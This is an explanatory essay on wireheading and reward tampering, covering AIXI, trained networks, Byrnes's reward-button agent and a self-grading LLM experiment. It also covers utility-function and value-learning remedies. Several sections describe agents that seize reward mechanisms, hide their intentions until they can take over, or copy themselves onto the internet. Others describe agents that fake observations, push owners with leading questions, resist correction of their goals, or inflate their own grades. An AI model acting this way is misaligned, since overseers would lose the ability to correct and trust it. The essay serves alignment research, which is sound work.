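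While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so experience doesn't change their relative weights. The agent therefore continues to assign a probability of at least $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from $\pi$. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, departing is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is about 0.09, so an agent that expects more than 0.1 from following $\pi$ will follow it.

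If $\pi$ were the policy of working honestly and leaving the camera alone, AIXI would never hold up the card, because an honest reward of 0.8 is far above the threshold. The proof therefore shows that a universal prior can contain a strong enough bias, but the method has two drawbacks. First, the designer would already need to have written the honest policy as a program, and could then run that program instead of AIXI. Second, the bias restrains the agent only while it expects honest work to earn a reward above the threshold. If its expected reward fell below that, perhaps because the box showed that the world was in a terrible state, the agent would have little to lose by departing from $\pi$.

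The same theorem allows equally stubborn priors in the opposite direction, such as one that would keep AIXI from ever leaving the camera uncovered. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", under which an agent with a finite lifetime regards every policy as equally good, though they admit that the machine behind it is unnatural. They note that extra exploration can relieve the problem of bad priors. But it would also make the agent more likely to try the card, so the usual remedy for dogmatic priors would remove this protection.

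A narrower bias would lengthen only the programs in which reward depends on the camera. Building it would require recognising those programs among all possible ones, and nothing in them is labelled "camera". One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea proposes teaching the agent instead, by holding cards in front of the camera during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that this message also needs a signal, such as a button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button", which is slightly longer but still fits what the agent has observed. He thinks that repeating such moves might lengthen the hypothesis as much as a designer wants, and would like people to find out whether the approach is reasonable.

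The choice of task alone can create the bias. A chess agent can explain its rewards with the rules of chess. The proximal alternative also has to describe a planet, a computer and a program that decides who won. If that took even 100 more bits, a test with the losses and gains above would not be worthwhile at any horizon shorter than about $10^{30}$ cycles. The agent would also struggle to devise a test because it can only move pieces.

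An agent that manages a warehouse has to model cameras and computers to do its job. Once its programs include those models, a program that prints the camera's number needs hardly any more bits than one that prints the box's. So the natural protection is weaker for agents that understand the world well enough to be widely useful than for agents with narrow tasks.

### Whether trained agents want reward

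All of this concerns an agent that plans for reward by definition. When engineers train a neural network with reinforcement learning, the reward usually plays a different part in the mathematics. A simple training rule called REINFORCE changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline such as the recent average reward, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. An above-average reward makes the action more probable next time. The network doesn't need to receive $r$ as an input, or to contain anything that stands for it.

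In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. On his account, reward "chisels" patterns of thought into the network. Rewarding an agent for picking up trash, for example, strengthens whatever inside it recognises trash, looks for it and puts it away. He adds that reward isn't best understood as a utility function, because it mechanically changes the network rather than expressing how good outcomes are. The host of Hear This Idea compares this kind of training to breeding from the best dog in each litter. The dogs get better at the task over the generations without learning that a breeder is selecting them.

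The objection doesn't apply to AIXI, but it does show that conclusions about AIXI don't carry over to a trained network just because both have something called "reward". The training rule still leaves open what kind of network training produces. If a routine for finding out what gets rewarded and then doing it led to more reward in training than a fondness for trash did, the rule would strengthen that routine.

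Cohen thinks the disagreement is partly about wording. He would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while others would say that it just wants to win. He prefers his wording because it makes clear that such an outcome requires an enormous bias towards the distal hypothesis. In these terms, Turner's trash collector resembles an AIXI agent whose prior adds hundreds of bits to the length of the proximal program.

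An agent that has to learn new tasks is harder to describe as wanting only one thing. Cohen imagines one that gets 50 runs at one video game and then moves on to another. To do well, it must use the first few runs to find out what counts as success, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It could then tamper with that observation. Similarly, an assistant that works to hear its user say "perfect, that's great" could interfere with what its microphone picks up.

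This reply is good because it works whether or not the agent has any concept of reward. It still needs a further step, because an agent can use a score as evidence without making the score its goal. For example, a student may check her marks to find out whether she understands algebra, without wanting to change them.

Cohen also finds it hard to believe that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. The host brings up evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making most of them care about it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and works only on lives that people have actually lived, so it has had no time to adapt us to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a learned model of the world can try out a policy in imagined situations and correct it before they arise. That is a real difference, but imagined practice would teach an agent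 to tamper only if the learned model predicted a high reward for tampering, and a model that had converged on the distal hypothesis would not predict one.

### Wanting the button

*Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a different type of agent. It has a world model that predicts where a plan will lead and a learned value function that scores the prediction. Reward only adjusts the value function afterwards, so the agent chooses each plan using the values it already has.

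Byrnes supposes that a programmer connects the reward function to a physical button on a wall. The agent sees somebody press the button, for example on a video feed, and immediately gets the reward, so its value function learns to give button presses a high score. If each press moved the score halfway to the reward of 1, three presses would take it from 0 to 0.875. Byrnes compares this with addiction, where a person needs to have tried a drug a few times, not just heard of it. He adds that the agent should already understand the world, that any other drives should be much weaker or switched off, and that people should have a record of pressing the button when they said they would.

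The agent would then work for button presses. Byrnes imagines giving it \$100,000 and promising to press the button if he can later withdraw \$1 billion from the same account and a year of checking turns up no law-breaking or other misconduct. He calls this a terrible plan, because an agent that became capable enough would seize the button and probably wipe out most or all of humanity to protect it. He analyses it because people will be tempted to try it.

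Byrnes says in the comments that this agent wants the button pressed, which is different from wanting reward. Similarly, a hungry person wants food, not the reward that eating produces in the brain. He thinks the agent probably wouldn't want reward itself under the conditions he describes, though he can't rule it out. AIXI doesn't want the button pressed for its own sake, so it would short the wire behind the wall instead if that were an easier way to set its reward.

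Some readers doubted that the agent's goal would stay fixed on the button. One pointed out that human addicts often wish they didn't want the drug, or look for a better one, and suggested that the agent might generalise in equally strange ways. Byrnes replied that addicts want to quit because they have other drives, and that his instructions remove those drives. An agent that kept learning might try pressing other red buttons, but it would get no reward and lose interest. Another reader asked whether an agent that reflected on its values would endorse only button presses, or also the things it had learned to value as steps towards them. Byrnes admits in his post that it is hard to predict how a learned value function will behave in unfamiliar situations, especially when the agent can do something irreversible, such as modifying itself.

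A third reader asked how this could be consistent with Turner's argument that a trash-collecting agent would avoid a reward button because pressing it might change its values. Byrnes answered that Turner was probably thinking mostly of "model-free" training, such as REINFORCE. He also thinks both arguments are correct. Turner claims that such agents don't necessarily end up wanting the button pressed, while Byrnes claims that a designer can deliberately produce one that does.

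Hiding the button would be closer to what Turner describes. In a variant that Byrnes discusses, the agent sends an email, the programmers pause it while they read and score the email, and it gets the reward when it resumes, so sending a good email feels satisfying in itself. But in the comments he predicts that such an agent would learn to value seeming to complete the task, and to see getting caught as the bad thing about misbehaving. It might then want to get a copy of itself onto the internet to gather power. If he is right, an agent can be dangerous to its operators without wanting either the button or the reward.

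### Reinterpreting past rewards

Byrnes's agent learns to want whatever it noticed just before the reward. A more knowledgeable agent might later attribute its past rewards to something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent that never had the chance to tamper with its reward mechanism during training could later reinterpret all its past rewards as coming from that mechanism. The paper's example is a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once it is a grown grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from its trainer's hands.

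For an AI system, the equivalent of the fish is a number in a computer's memory. Suppose people have trained an agent on many kinds of requests. A simple agent might associate reward with satisfying each kind. An agent that understood its own training could see that satisfying any of them wrote a high number to the same memory location. Bengio and colleagues argue that the only "correct" way for this agent to generalise is to take control of the reward, because it would then get the maximum reward at every step, even when it couldn't satisfy a request. To avoid being shut down, such an agent would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over.

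The argument is sound for an agent that aims at reward, though for AIXI it adds little to the example of the card in front of the camera. Whether it applies to a trained network depends on what goals the network already has. An employee who discovers that her wages are just a number in a bank's database might change her plans if she works for the money, but probably not if she works because she likes the job. The bear example doesn't help settle this, because the bear wanted fish before anyone trained it, while a network has no goal involving a number in memory at the start.

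The example with many kinds of requests is more persuasive. If training rewards thousands of unrelated tasks, "make the number high" may be a simpler aim for a network to learn than a fondness for each task. But "do what people ask" is also simple and fits the same training history. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would need to know a lot about computing and machine learning to foresee that an untried form of tampering would work, but they point out that AI companies are trying to build systems with those skills.

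The table compares the four agents, on the assumption that each is capable enough to act on its aims.

| Agent | What it pursues | Would it seize the button? | Would it bypass the button and set the number directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The total reward it receives | Yes, if the expected gain justifies the risk | Yes, if that is cheaper |
| Turner's trash collector | Trash put away | No | No |
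| Byrnes's button-trained agent | The pressing of the button | Yes | Probably not |
| Bengio and colleagues' capable agent | High reward in memory at every step | Yes, if it needs the button | Yes |

Whether the agent wants the button pressed or wants the reward number itself makes little difference to anyone standing between it and the button. It matters more to an engineer deciding what to protect, because a lock on the button would not stop an agent that wanted the number and could reach the wire.

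### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when a trained model can set its own reward. They used two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They trained the models with REINFORCE for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples of each task.

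The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also gave its own answer a grade between 0 and 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from the model's control over its reward, not from the act of grading.

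On summaries, the Llama model in the selfgrade condition quickly reached a reward of about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting measured as the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews in the selfgrade condition. The Mistral model also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn to inflate its grades and still do the task.

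The figure of 0.92 overstates the effect of controlling the reward, because inflation on summaries was already about 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflating the grade brought no benefit. The difference between the two conditions, about 0.37, is a better estimate of that effect. Part of the inflation in the honest condition probably comes from the external score, ROUGE, which counts overlapping words and can be low for a good summary that uses different words. On arithmetic and film reviews, inflation in the honest condition was close to zero or negative.

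Africa and Ting also prove that an ideal reward-maximiser will manipulate its reward if doing so always yields the maximum and honest work yields less. The models behaved as the proof predicts, but this doesn't show that they wanted reward. A high grade was an ordinary output that they could produce from the first round, and REINFORCE strengthens any output that precedes a high reward. Turner's account would predict the same grades.

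The experiment therefore gives good evidence that training will reinforce tampering if the model can tamper during training. It doesn't test Bengio and colleagues' claim about an agent that first gets the chance to tamper after training. Testing that would require training a model on honest scores, letting it learn how its reward reaches it, and only then giving it access to the mechanism. Bengio and colleagues do cite a 2024 study by Denison and others as evidence that advanced models can carry out weak forms of reward tampering in engineered scenarios. Africa and Ting warn that a model aware of its situation might also inflate grades that don't affect its reward, since people may use those grades to decide whether to deploy it.

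## A utility function in place of the reward input

An agent that maximises a reward number has a motive to take control of whatever produces it. A designer could therefore replace the reward channel with a utility function built into the agent, a rule that scores possible outcomes. Each percept would then be only an observation. The agent would still learn and plan as AIXI does, but it would choose the actions with the highest expected utility.

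Removing the reward channel does not by itself stop an agent from faking its observations. The goal-seeking agent with a delusion box had no reward input, yet it faked the observations that satisfied its goal. Whether an agent does this depends on what its utility function takes as input.

Suppose a robot's owner wants diamonds in a vault. Two heaps of ten stones lie outside, one of diamonds and one of glass, and the vault has room for one heap. The robot can tell the heaps apart only by testing stones in front of its camera, which destroys two of the diamonds. It could instead tape a photograph of ten diamonds over the lens and carry in a heap at random. Two environment programs of equal length fit its history, one with the diamonds on the left and one with them on the right, so each has a probability of 0.5.

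Suppose first that the robot is an ordinary AIXI agent. A separate program counts the diamonds in the camera's final picture and sends a tenth of the count as the reward. Testing the heaps brings a reward of 0.8, but the photograph brings 1 under both programs, so AIXI uses the photograph.

### Scoring the history

In the first version without a reward channel, a utility function $u$ scores the whole sequence of actions and observations:

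$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} u(a_1 o_1 \ldots a_m o_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 \ldots o_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

This formula differs from AIXI's only in that $u$ replaces the sum of rewards and the programs no longer print rewards. If $u$ counts the diamonds in the last picture, the robot still prefers the photograph, because the score depends only on what the camera records.

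A function over histories can also take the robot's actions into account. The designer could assign 0 to any history in which the robot tapes something over the lens, but the robot could then turn the camera towards a poster of diamonds, or persuade a visitor to put up the photograph. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, points out that the instructions against faking would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any flaw in them.

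### Scoring the world

Mennen's own proposal starts from the observation that an environment program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens, including what the agent never sees. In AIXI's formula the sum of rewards stands to the left of the sum over programs. It can move inside that sum without changing any choice, because all the programs in the sum print the same rewards. Mennen then replaces it with a utility function that takes the program itself as an input:

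$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \; \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 \ldots o_m} u(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Two programs that print the same observations can now have different utilities. If the robot covers its lens and carries in the left heap, both programs print a picture of ten diamonds, but the vault holds ten diamonds in one program and none in the other, so the expected utility is 0.5.

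| What determines the score | Test the heaps | Tape up the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the camera's count | 0.8 | 1 |
| Last observation | 0.8 | 1 |
| Observations and actions, with 0 for taping | 0.8 | 0, but a trick the rule doesn't cover scores 1 |
| Environment program and actions | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The robot in the bottom row has a reason to keep its camera accurate, because it needs the camera to find the diamonds. Once it has filled the vault, it could put up the photograph without gaining or losing anything.

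A function over histories could, in principle, produce the same behaviour. The designer would score each history by averaging $u(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ over the programs that fit it, weighting each program by $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The history with the covered lens would score 0.5, since both programs still fit it. So the first version fails because it treats the last picture as accurate. A better function has to estimate what is probably in the vault from everything the agent has seen and done.

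Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes something closer to what an engineer could build. The agent picks the single program $q$ that best explains its history $h$. This program may use chance, so the same history could have come from many different sequences $z$ of hidden states. The utility of the history is the average over them:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z).$$

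Hibbard compares this with his own concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He infers this from his observations, but he cares about the dogs themselves, so he avoids delusions that would stop him knowing how they are.

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the agent directly observes a bit that takes a random new value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the bit, and it can overwrite its own view of the bit. If it leaves its view alone, it is certain of the bit on three steps in four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its view, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. In the other example, the agent must match a bit it never sees, which it infers from two bits it does see. It again scores higher by leaving its observations alone.

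Both examples depend on the environment continuing to change at random. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so it would have no reason to fake its observations or to protect them. He presents the examples as demonstrations and does not claim a proof for a broad class of agents.

### The number inside the machine

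Any machine that implements such a function has to compute a number in its hardware. In *Learning What to Value* (Tyler, 2011), a newsgroup discussion, Curt Welch argued that this makes every utility maximiser a reward maximiser. One part of the machine calculates a value, another picks actions to maximise the calculated value, and a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it can modify the first part. Welch thought it made no difference whether people called that part the agent or the environment.

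The agent uses the number from its utility function to compare plans, not as the goal of those plans. Suppose a robot whose utility calculator counts the diamonds in a vault considers making the calculator return 1 in every situation. It evaluates this plan by applying its current calculator to what would happen if the plan went ahead. If the altered robot would stop work and let thieves empty the vault, the plan scores 0, even though the altered calculator would return 1.

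In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove that this reply holds for some agents and fails for others. They compare three ways of valuing a future in which the agent may have changed itself. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. An "ignorant" agent uses its current function but assumes it will keep choosing actions as it does now. A "realistic" agent also uses its current function, and accounts for how any change would affect its later actions.

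Suppose the vault is worth 0.8 per cycle while the robot guards it, 100 cycles remain, and the robot would stop guarding it if its utility function always returned 1.

| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of changing it to "always 1" | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 80 | 100 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 80 | 80 | Either |
| Realistic | 80 | 0 | Keeps it |

Welch's description therefore fits the hedonistic agent. The realistic agent could be just as able to rewrite its calculator, but it expects to lose by doing so. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent will make only harmless changes to itself, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. Hibbard had already proved a weaker result, for an agent that modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement.

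Their theorem does not cover an agent that alters its percepts, so a realistic agent whose function counted diamonds in the last picture would keep that function and still tape up the photograph. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what its self-modifications will do. Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed as if their actions could never affect themselves are typically "ignorant," and AIXI's formula makes that assumption. An AIXI-style robot with a utility function would have no motive to overwrite its calculator, but it might damage the calculator by accident.

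Tyler partly agreed with Welch. He expected machines like these to wirehead unless their builders took special care, though he did not think all of them would. He also saw an advantage in putting the evaluation inside the agent, because the builder can then supply the goal directly instead of leaving the agent to work it out from an external judge's rewards.

### The designer as the source

If the agent has a utility function instead of a reward input, its goal comes from the designer, who has to specify it before the agent starts work. An operator, by contrast, can correct a reward later. Ordinary AIXI keeps learning about its reward function, as Genewein and colleagues describe, but an agent with a fixed utility function is uncertain only about the world.

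Suppose the designer defined a diamond as a hard, transparent stone. The robot would fill the vault with quartz whenever quartz was easier to get than diamonds. It could learn from the owner's complaints that he or she disliked quartz, but the owner's dislike would not lower the robot's utility. An operator with a reward button could at least have stopped rewarding the robot for quartz.

The designer could not count on correcting the definition later, because the realistic agent resists changes to its utility function, whoever makes them. It expects a corrected version of itself to collect less quartz, so it defends a bad utility function for the same reason it avoids corrupting a good one. Everitt and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of realistic agents.

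Hutter used rewards because, except in special cases, nobody can write down a utility function in advance. A utility function that takes the environment program as its input is even harder to write, because the designer has to say what counts as a diamond in worlds nobody has yet described.

### Finding diamonds in an unknown world

Mennen writes that the function only has to compute everything that happens in a program and decide how desirable it is. For diamonds, the second step is very hard, because the function has to find the diamonds in every program, including ones no human has ever read. One program might track individual atoms, so that a diamond is a lattice of carbon. Another might compute quantum fields and contain nothing that corresponds neatly to an atom. A third might keep a list of objects in its own code.

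When an agent replaces its model of the world, its old goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent that learned classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model without atoms, it can't evaluate anything until it has translated its goal.

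De Blanc tested one method of translating a goal into a new model on a very small case. An agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. The method searches for two probabilistic maps between the old and new models, one in each direction, that make each model's movements and observations match the other's as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, the right end of the new corridor mapped to the right end of the old one, so the translated goal was still to stand at the right end. The new middle position was split almost equally between the two old middle positions.

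This is the intuitive answer, but the two models were nearly identical and the agent could see when it was at an end. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. He notes that AIXI avoids ontological crises because its reward is part of its percepts, and the set of possible percepts stays the same when its model of the world changes. He still finds rewards unsatisfactory because they are only a proxy for the changes a builder wants to see in the world.

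Hibbard proposes that the designer provide specifications, such as descriptions, images or sounds, which the agent matches against its model of the environment once it has learned one. A utility function might refer to John Smith's health, and the agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in its model. If a specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard concedes that the approach requires some prior knowledge of the environment, but he expects designers to have enough when they build agents for the physical world.

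A specification can also match the wrong thing. If the designer specified diamonds by a set of photographs, the closest match in the robot's model might be whatever makes the camera record such pictures. A photograph taped in front of the camera would then count as a diamond, and the robot would have adopted the proximal hypothesis about its own goal. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replies that an agent with an inaccurate model would have simpler problems than wireheading. Someone who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot himself while drying his hair. That is a good answer to errors about the world, which tend to show up in the agent's observations, but it doesn't help if the model is accurate and the specification picks out the wrong part of it.

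The agent's experience cannot fully solve this problem either. A program remains a candidate only if it predicts observations correctly. If the real world is too complicated for any program to model exactly, as a world containing a second AIXI would be, the agent has only approximations. The program that best approximates what the camera will show may still be a poor guide to what is in the vault.

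### Worlds with too many diamonds

Even a function that recognised every diamond could leave the agent unable to choose. Suppose that utility is the number of diamonds, and that some programs contain enormous numbers of them. A program needs few bits to specify a huge number that has a short description. The lengths in the table are invented for illustration.

| Diamonds in the program | Extra bits | Weight | Contribution to expected utility |
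|---|---|---|---|
| $10$ | 10 | $2^{-10}$ | about 0.01 |
| $10^{10}$ | 20 | $2^{-20}$ | about 9,500 |
| $10^{10^{10}}$ | 30 | $2^{-30}$ | still close to $10^{10^{10}}$ |

Each row is less probable than the one before, but the number of diamonds grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the sum does not converge. De Blanc had proved a general result of this kind in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009). If an agent gives some probability to every computable environment, and its utility is a computable function of its percepts with no upper limit, then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined.

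The proof uses the largest number that any of the first $n$ computer programs outputs. As $n$ grows, this number exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc turns the programs that output these numbers into environments that fit the agent's history so far and then give it percepts whose utility is at least the program's output. The probabilities of these environments have a computable lower bound, and the utilities exceed the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often, so infinitely many environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility. This happens whatever the agent does, so the agent can't use expected utility to prefer one policy to another.

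The theorem applies to utility functions over percepts. De Blanc calls this restriction perhaps his most questionable assumption, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. For utility functions over programs, convergence depends on the function, though he thinks his argument might extend to some of these functions. Judging by the table, a function that counts diamonds would still fail.

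De Blanc thinks the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function, and Mennen assumes a bound throughout. For example, the designer could score $n$ diamonds as $n/(n+100)$, which gives 0.5 for 100 diamonds, 0.9 for 900 and almost 1 for a million. De Blanc's other suggestions include considering fewer environments and using an uncomputable utility function. Ordinary AIXI avoids the problem because its rewards have an upper limit and its horizon is finite.

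The bound also affects how the agent behaves once it has many diamonds. With a million, it can gain at most 0.0001 utility by collecting more, so it would put most of its effort into making sure it never loses them. An agent that has secured its reward channel has the same incentive to protect what it has. A utility function over the world can stop the agent from deceiving itself about diamonds, but it gives the agent no reason to leave people any resources.

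### Utilities for histories that end

Mennen's post and Hibbard's examples left the general mathematics unfinished. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, develop it for utility functions over histories, whether or not the percepts include rewards, partly because a utility function that users can specify may help with alignment. These functions score actions and observations, as in the first version above, so the framework allows functions that favour faked pictures.

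Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility to any desired accuracy. Without this condition, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent gets a utility of $1 - 1/t$ for pressing a button for the first time in cycle $t$. Waiting one more cycle always yields slightly more, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Mennen found the same problem and imposed a similar condition. Wyeth and Hutter argue that an optimal policy always exists for continuous functions.

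They also have to decide how to handle environment programs that stop printing percepts. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's risk of death, with a reward of 0 from then on. Under this interpretation, a general utility function needs a score for every history that ends. For the diamond robot, the designer could give a full vault the same score whether or not the robot survived to see it. The robot could then accept its own destruction to protect the diamonds, whereas an agent rewarded in every cycle could not accept destruction for that reason.

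Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance instead. When a program stops producing output, it has failed to predict what comes next, and the agent has no probabilities for the possibilities. They compute value with the Choquet integral, a kind of average for probabilities that don't add up to one. It equals the lowest expected utility over every way of dividing the missing probability among possible continuations.

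If all rewards are at least 0 and 0 is one of them, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. They can disagree in other cases. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If ending means death, always choosing action 2 is worth $2/3$, so the agent chooses action 1. If ending means ignorance, the worst continuation is the lowest available reward, 1, in every remaining cycle. Always choosing action 2 is then worth $4/3$, so the agent chooses action 2.

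The same reasoning removes the incentive to die from an agent whose rewards run from −1 to 0. Such an agent gains by dying if death counts as 0. But if it treats the end of its percepts as a lack of information and assumes the worst, it expects −1 in every remaining cycle.

The worst-case value also has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, a program can also approximate the agent's best achievable value from below. This is not true in general under the death reading with negative rewards. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead.

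## Reward as evidence about what people want

In value learning, a designer who can't write down the right utility function can instead give the agent several candidates and a probability for each. The agent treats what people do, including any rewards they give, as evidence about which candidate is right. Reward is then information about what people want, rather than the agent's goal.

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed value learning for agents far more intelligent than people. (The newsgroup discussion between Tyler and Welch has the same title.) Dewey argues that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Since people have other goals, such agents will often work against those goals.

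Dewey's first alternative is the observation-utility maximiser, which scores its whole history with a fixed utility function. His value learner replaces that function with an average over many:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}\, a_k) \sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history so far, and $h$ runs over the complete histories that might follow. The first probability is the one the agent assigns to each history, given how it will act later. The second, $P(u \mid h)$, is the probability that $u$ is the right utility function if $h$ happens. As the forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent weights each possible future by the beliefs about utility that it would hold in that future.

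Suppose a robot has to fill a vault with stones and has two candidate utility functions. Only diamonds count under the first, which has probability 0.6. Quartz counts too under the second, which has probability 0.4. The robot has time to collect ten pieces of quartz or five diamonds, and utility is a tenth of the number of stones that count. It can also ask the owner, which takes as long as collecting one stone.

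| Plan | If only diamonds count | If quartz counts too | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect quartz | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Collect diamonds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask, then collect the right stones | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The robot asks because, whatever the answer, it will then know which utility function to serve, whereas a robot with a fixed utility function would never have a reason to ask.

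But the robot could also word its question so that the owner says yes to quartz whatever she wants. If $P(u \mid h)$ ignores the wording, the second function has probability 1 in every future that follows the leading question, and that plan scores 0.9, more than asking honestly. If $P(u \mid h)$ accounts for the wording, the answer carries no information, and the leading question is worth only 0.4, the value of the four diamonds the robot still has time to collect. Dewey's agent learns any utility function "so long as we provide them with an idea of what constitutes evidence", and in this example that idea determines whether the leading question is worth 0.9 or 0.4.

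### Learning utility from a reward signal

Everitt and Hutter made the proposal concrete with value reinforcement learning, in which the evidence is an ordinary reward. In their setup, the agent takes one action and receives one reward. The action leads to a state $s$, which a person evaluates with the true utility function. The evaluation passes through a sensor that the agent may have altered, and the agent receives the sensor's output $r$ as its reward.

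The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, predicts which states its actions lead to and which numbers will arrive, including the effects of an altered sensor. The second, $C$, gives a probability to each utility function. When the agent receives $r$ in state $s$, it discards every function that gives $s$ any other value and rescales the rest:

$$C(u \mid s, r) = \frac{C(u)\,[u(s) = r]}{C(r \mid s)}$$

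The bracket is 1 if $u(s) = r$ and 0 otherwise, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the total probability of the functions that survive.

In their worked example, a chess-playing agent can keep the game level or lose it. A level game has utility 0 under both candidate functions. Losing has utility −1 under the first, which has probability 2/3, and +1 under the second, which has probability 1/3. The first is correct. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it will be certain after the update that losing was good, because only the second function gives a lost game the value 1. It therefore values this plan at 1 and keeping the game level at 0.

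Everitt and Hutter prove that this happens in general. Every function that survives the update gives the state a utility of $r$, so the expected utility after the update is also $r$. An agent that maximises this quantity behaves just like an ordinary reward maximiser. Calling the reward "evidence" therefore makes no difference by itself, because the agent can gain as much by choosing its evidence as by choosing its reward.

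### A constraint on the agent's actions

Their remedy is to allow only actions for which the two sets of beliefs agree about the reward. For every reward $r$, and every state $s$ that the action might lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s).$$

In a lost game, $C$ implies a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3. If the sensor is intact, $B$ gives the same probabilities. If the sensor is stuck at +1, $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of +1, so the constraint rules out the action.

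| Action | Value without the constraint | Allowed? | Value with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the game level, sensor intact | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, sensor intact | −1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | No | – |

Under the constraint, no action changes the agent's beliefs about utility on average. Everitt and Hutter adapt this principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). The agent can still learn from what it observes. In their analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't tell you whether there is milk in it, but seeing the milk should. Taping a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look would violate the constraint.

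Their main theorem states that for any allowed action, the value reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} C(u)\,u(s).$$

The reward no longer appears in the quantity the agent maximizes, so the agent cannot gain by altering it. The argument assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree wherever the sensor is intact, that at least one action satisfies the constraint, and that the sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately alters it. This approach has an advantage over a rule against covering the camera, because the designer doesn't have to list the forbidden actions or be able to read from the agent's memory whether it believes it has altered its sensor.

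The designer must supply a $C$ that matches $B$. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states in which the sensor is certainly intact and solving for the probabilities that make $C$ and $B$ agree. They tried this in a toy model with 20 states, seven possible rewards from −3 to 3, and ten utility functions. Two well-chosen states were enough to recover $C$. The ordinary reward maximiser always picked a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent picked only allowed actions, which left the sensor alone under most settings.

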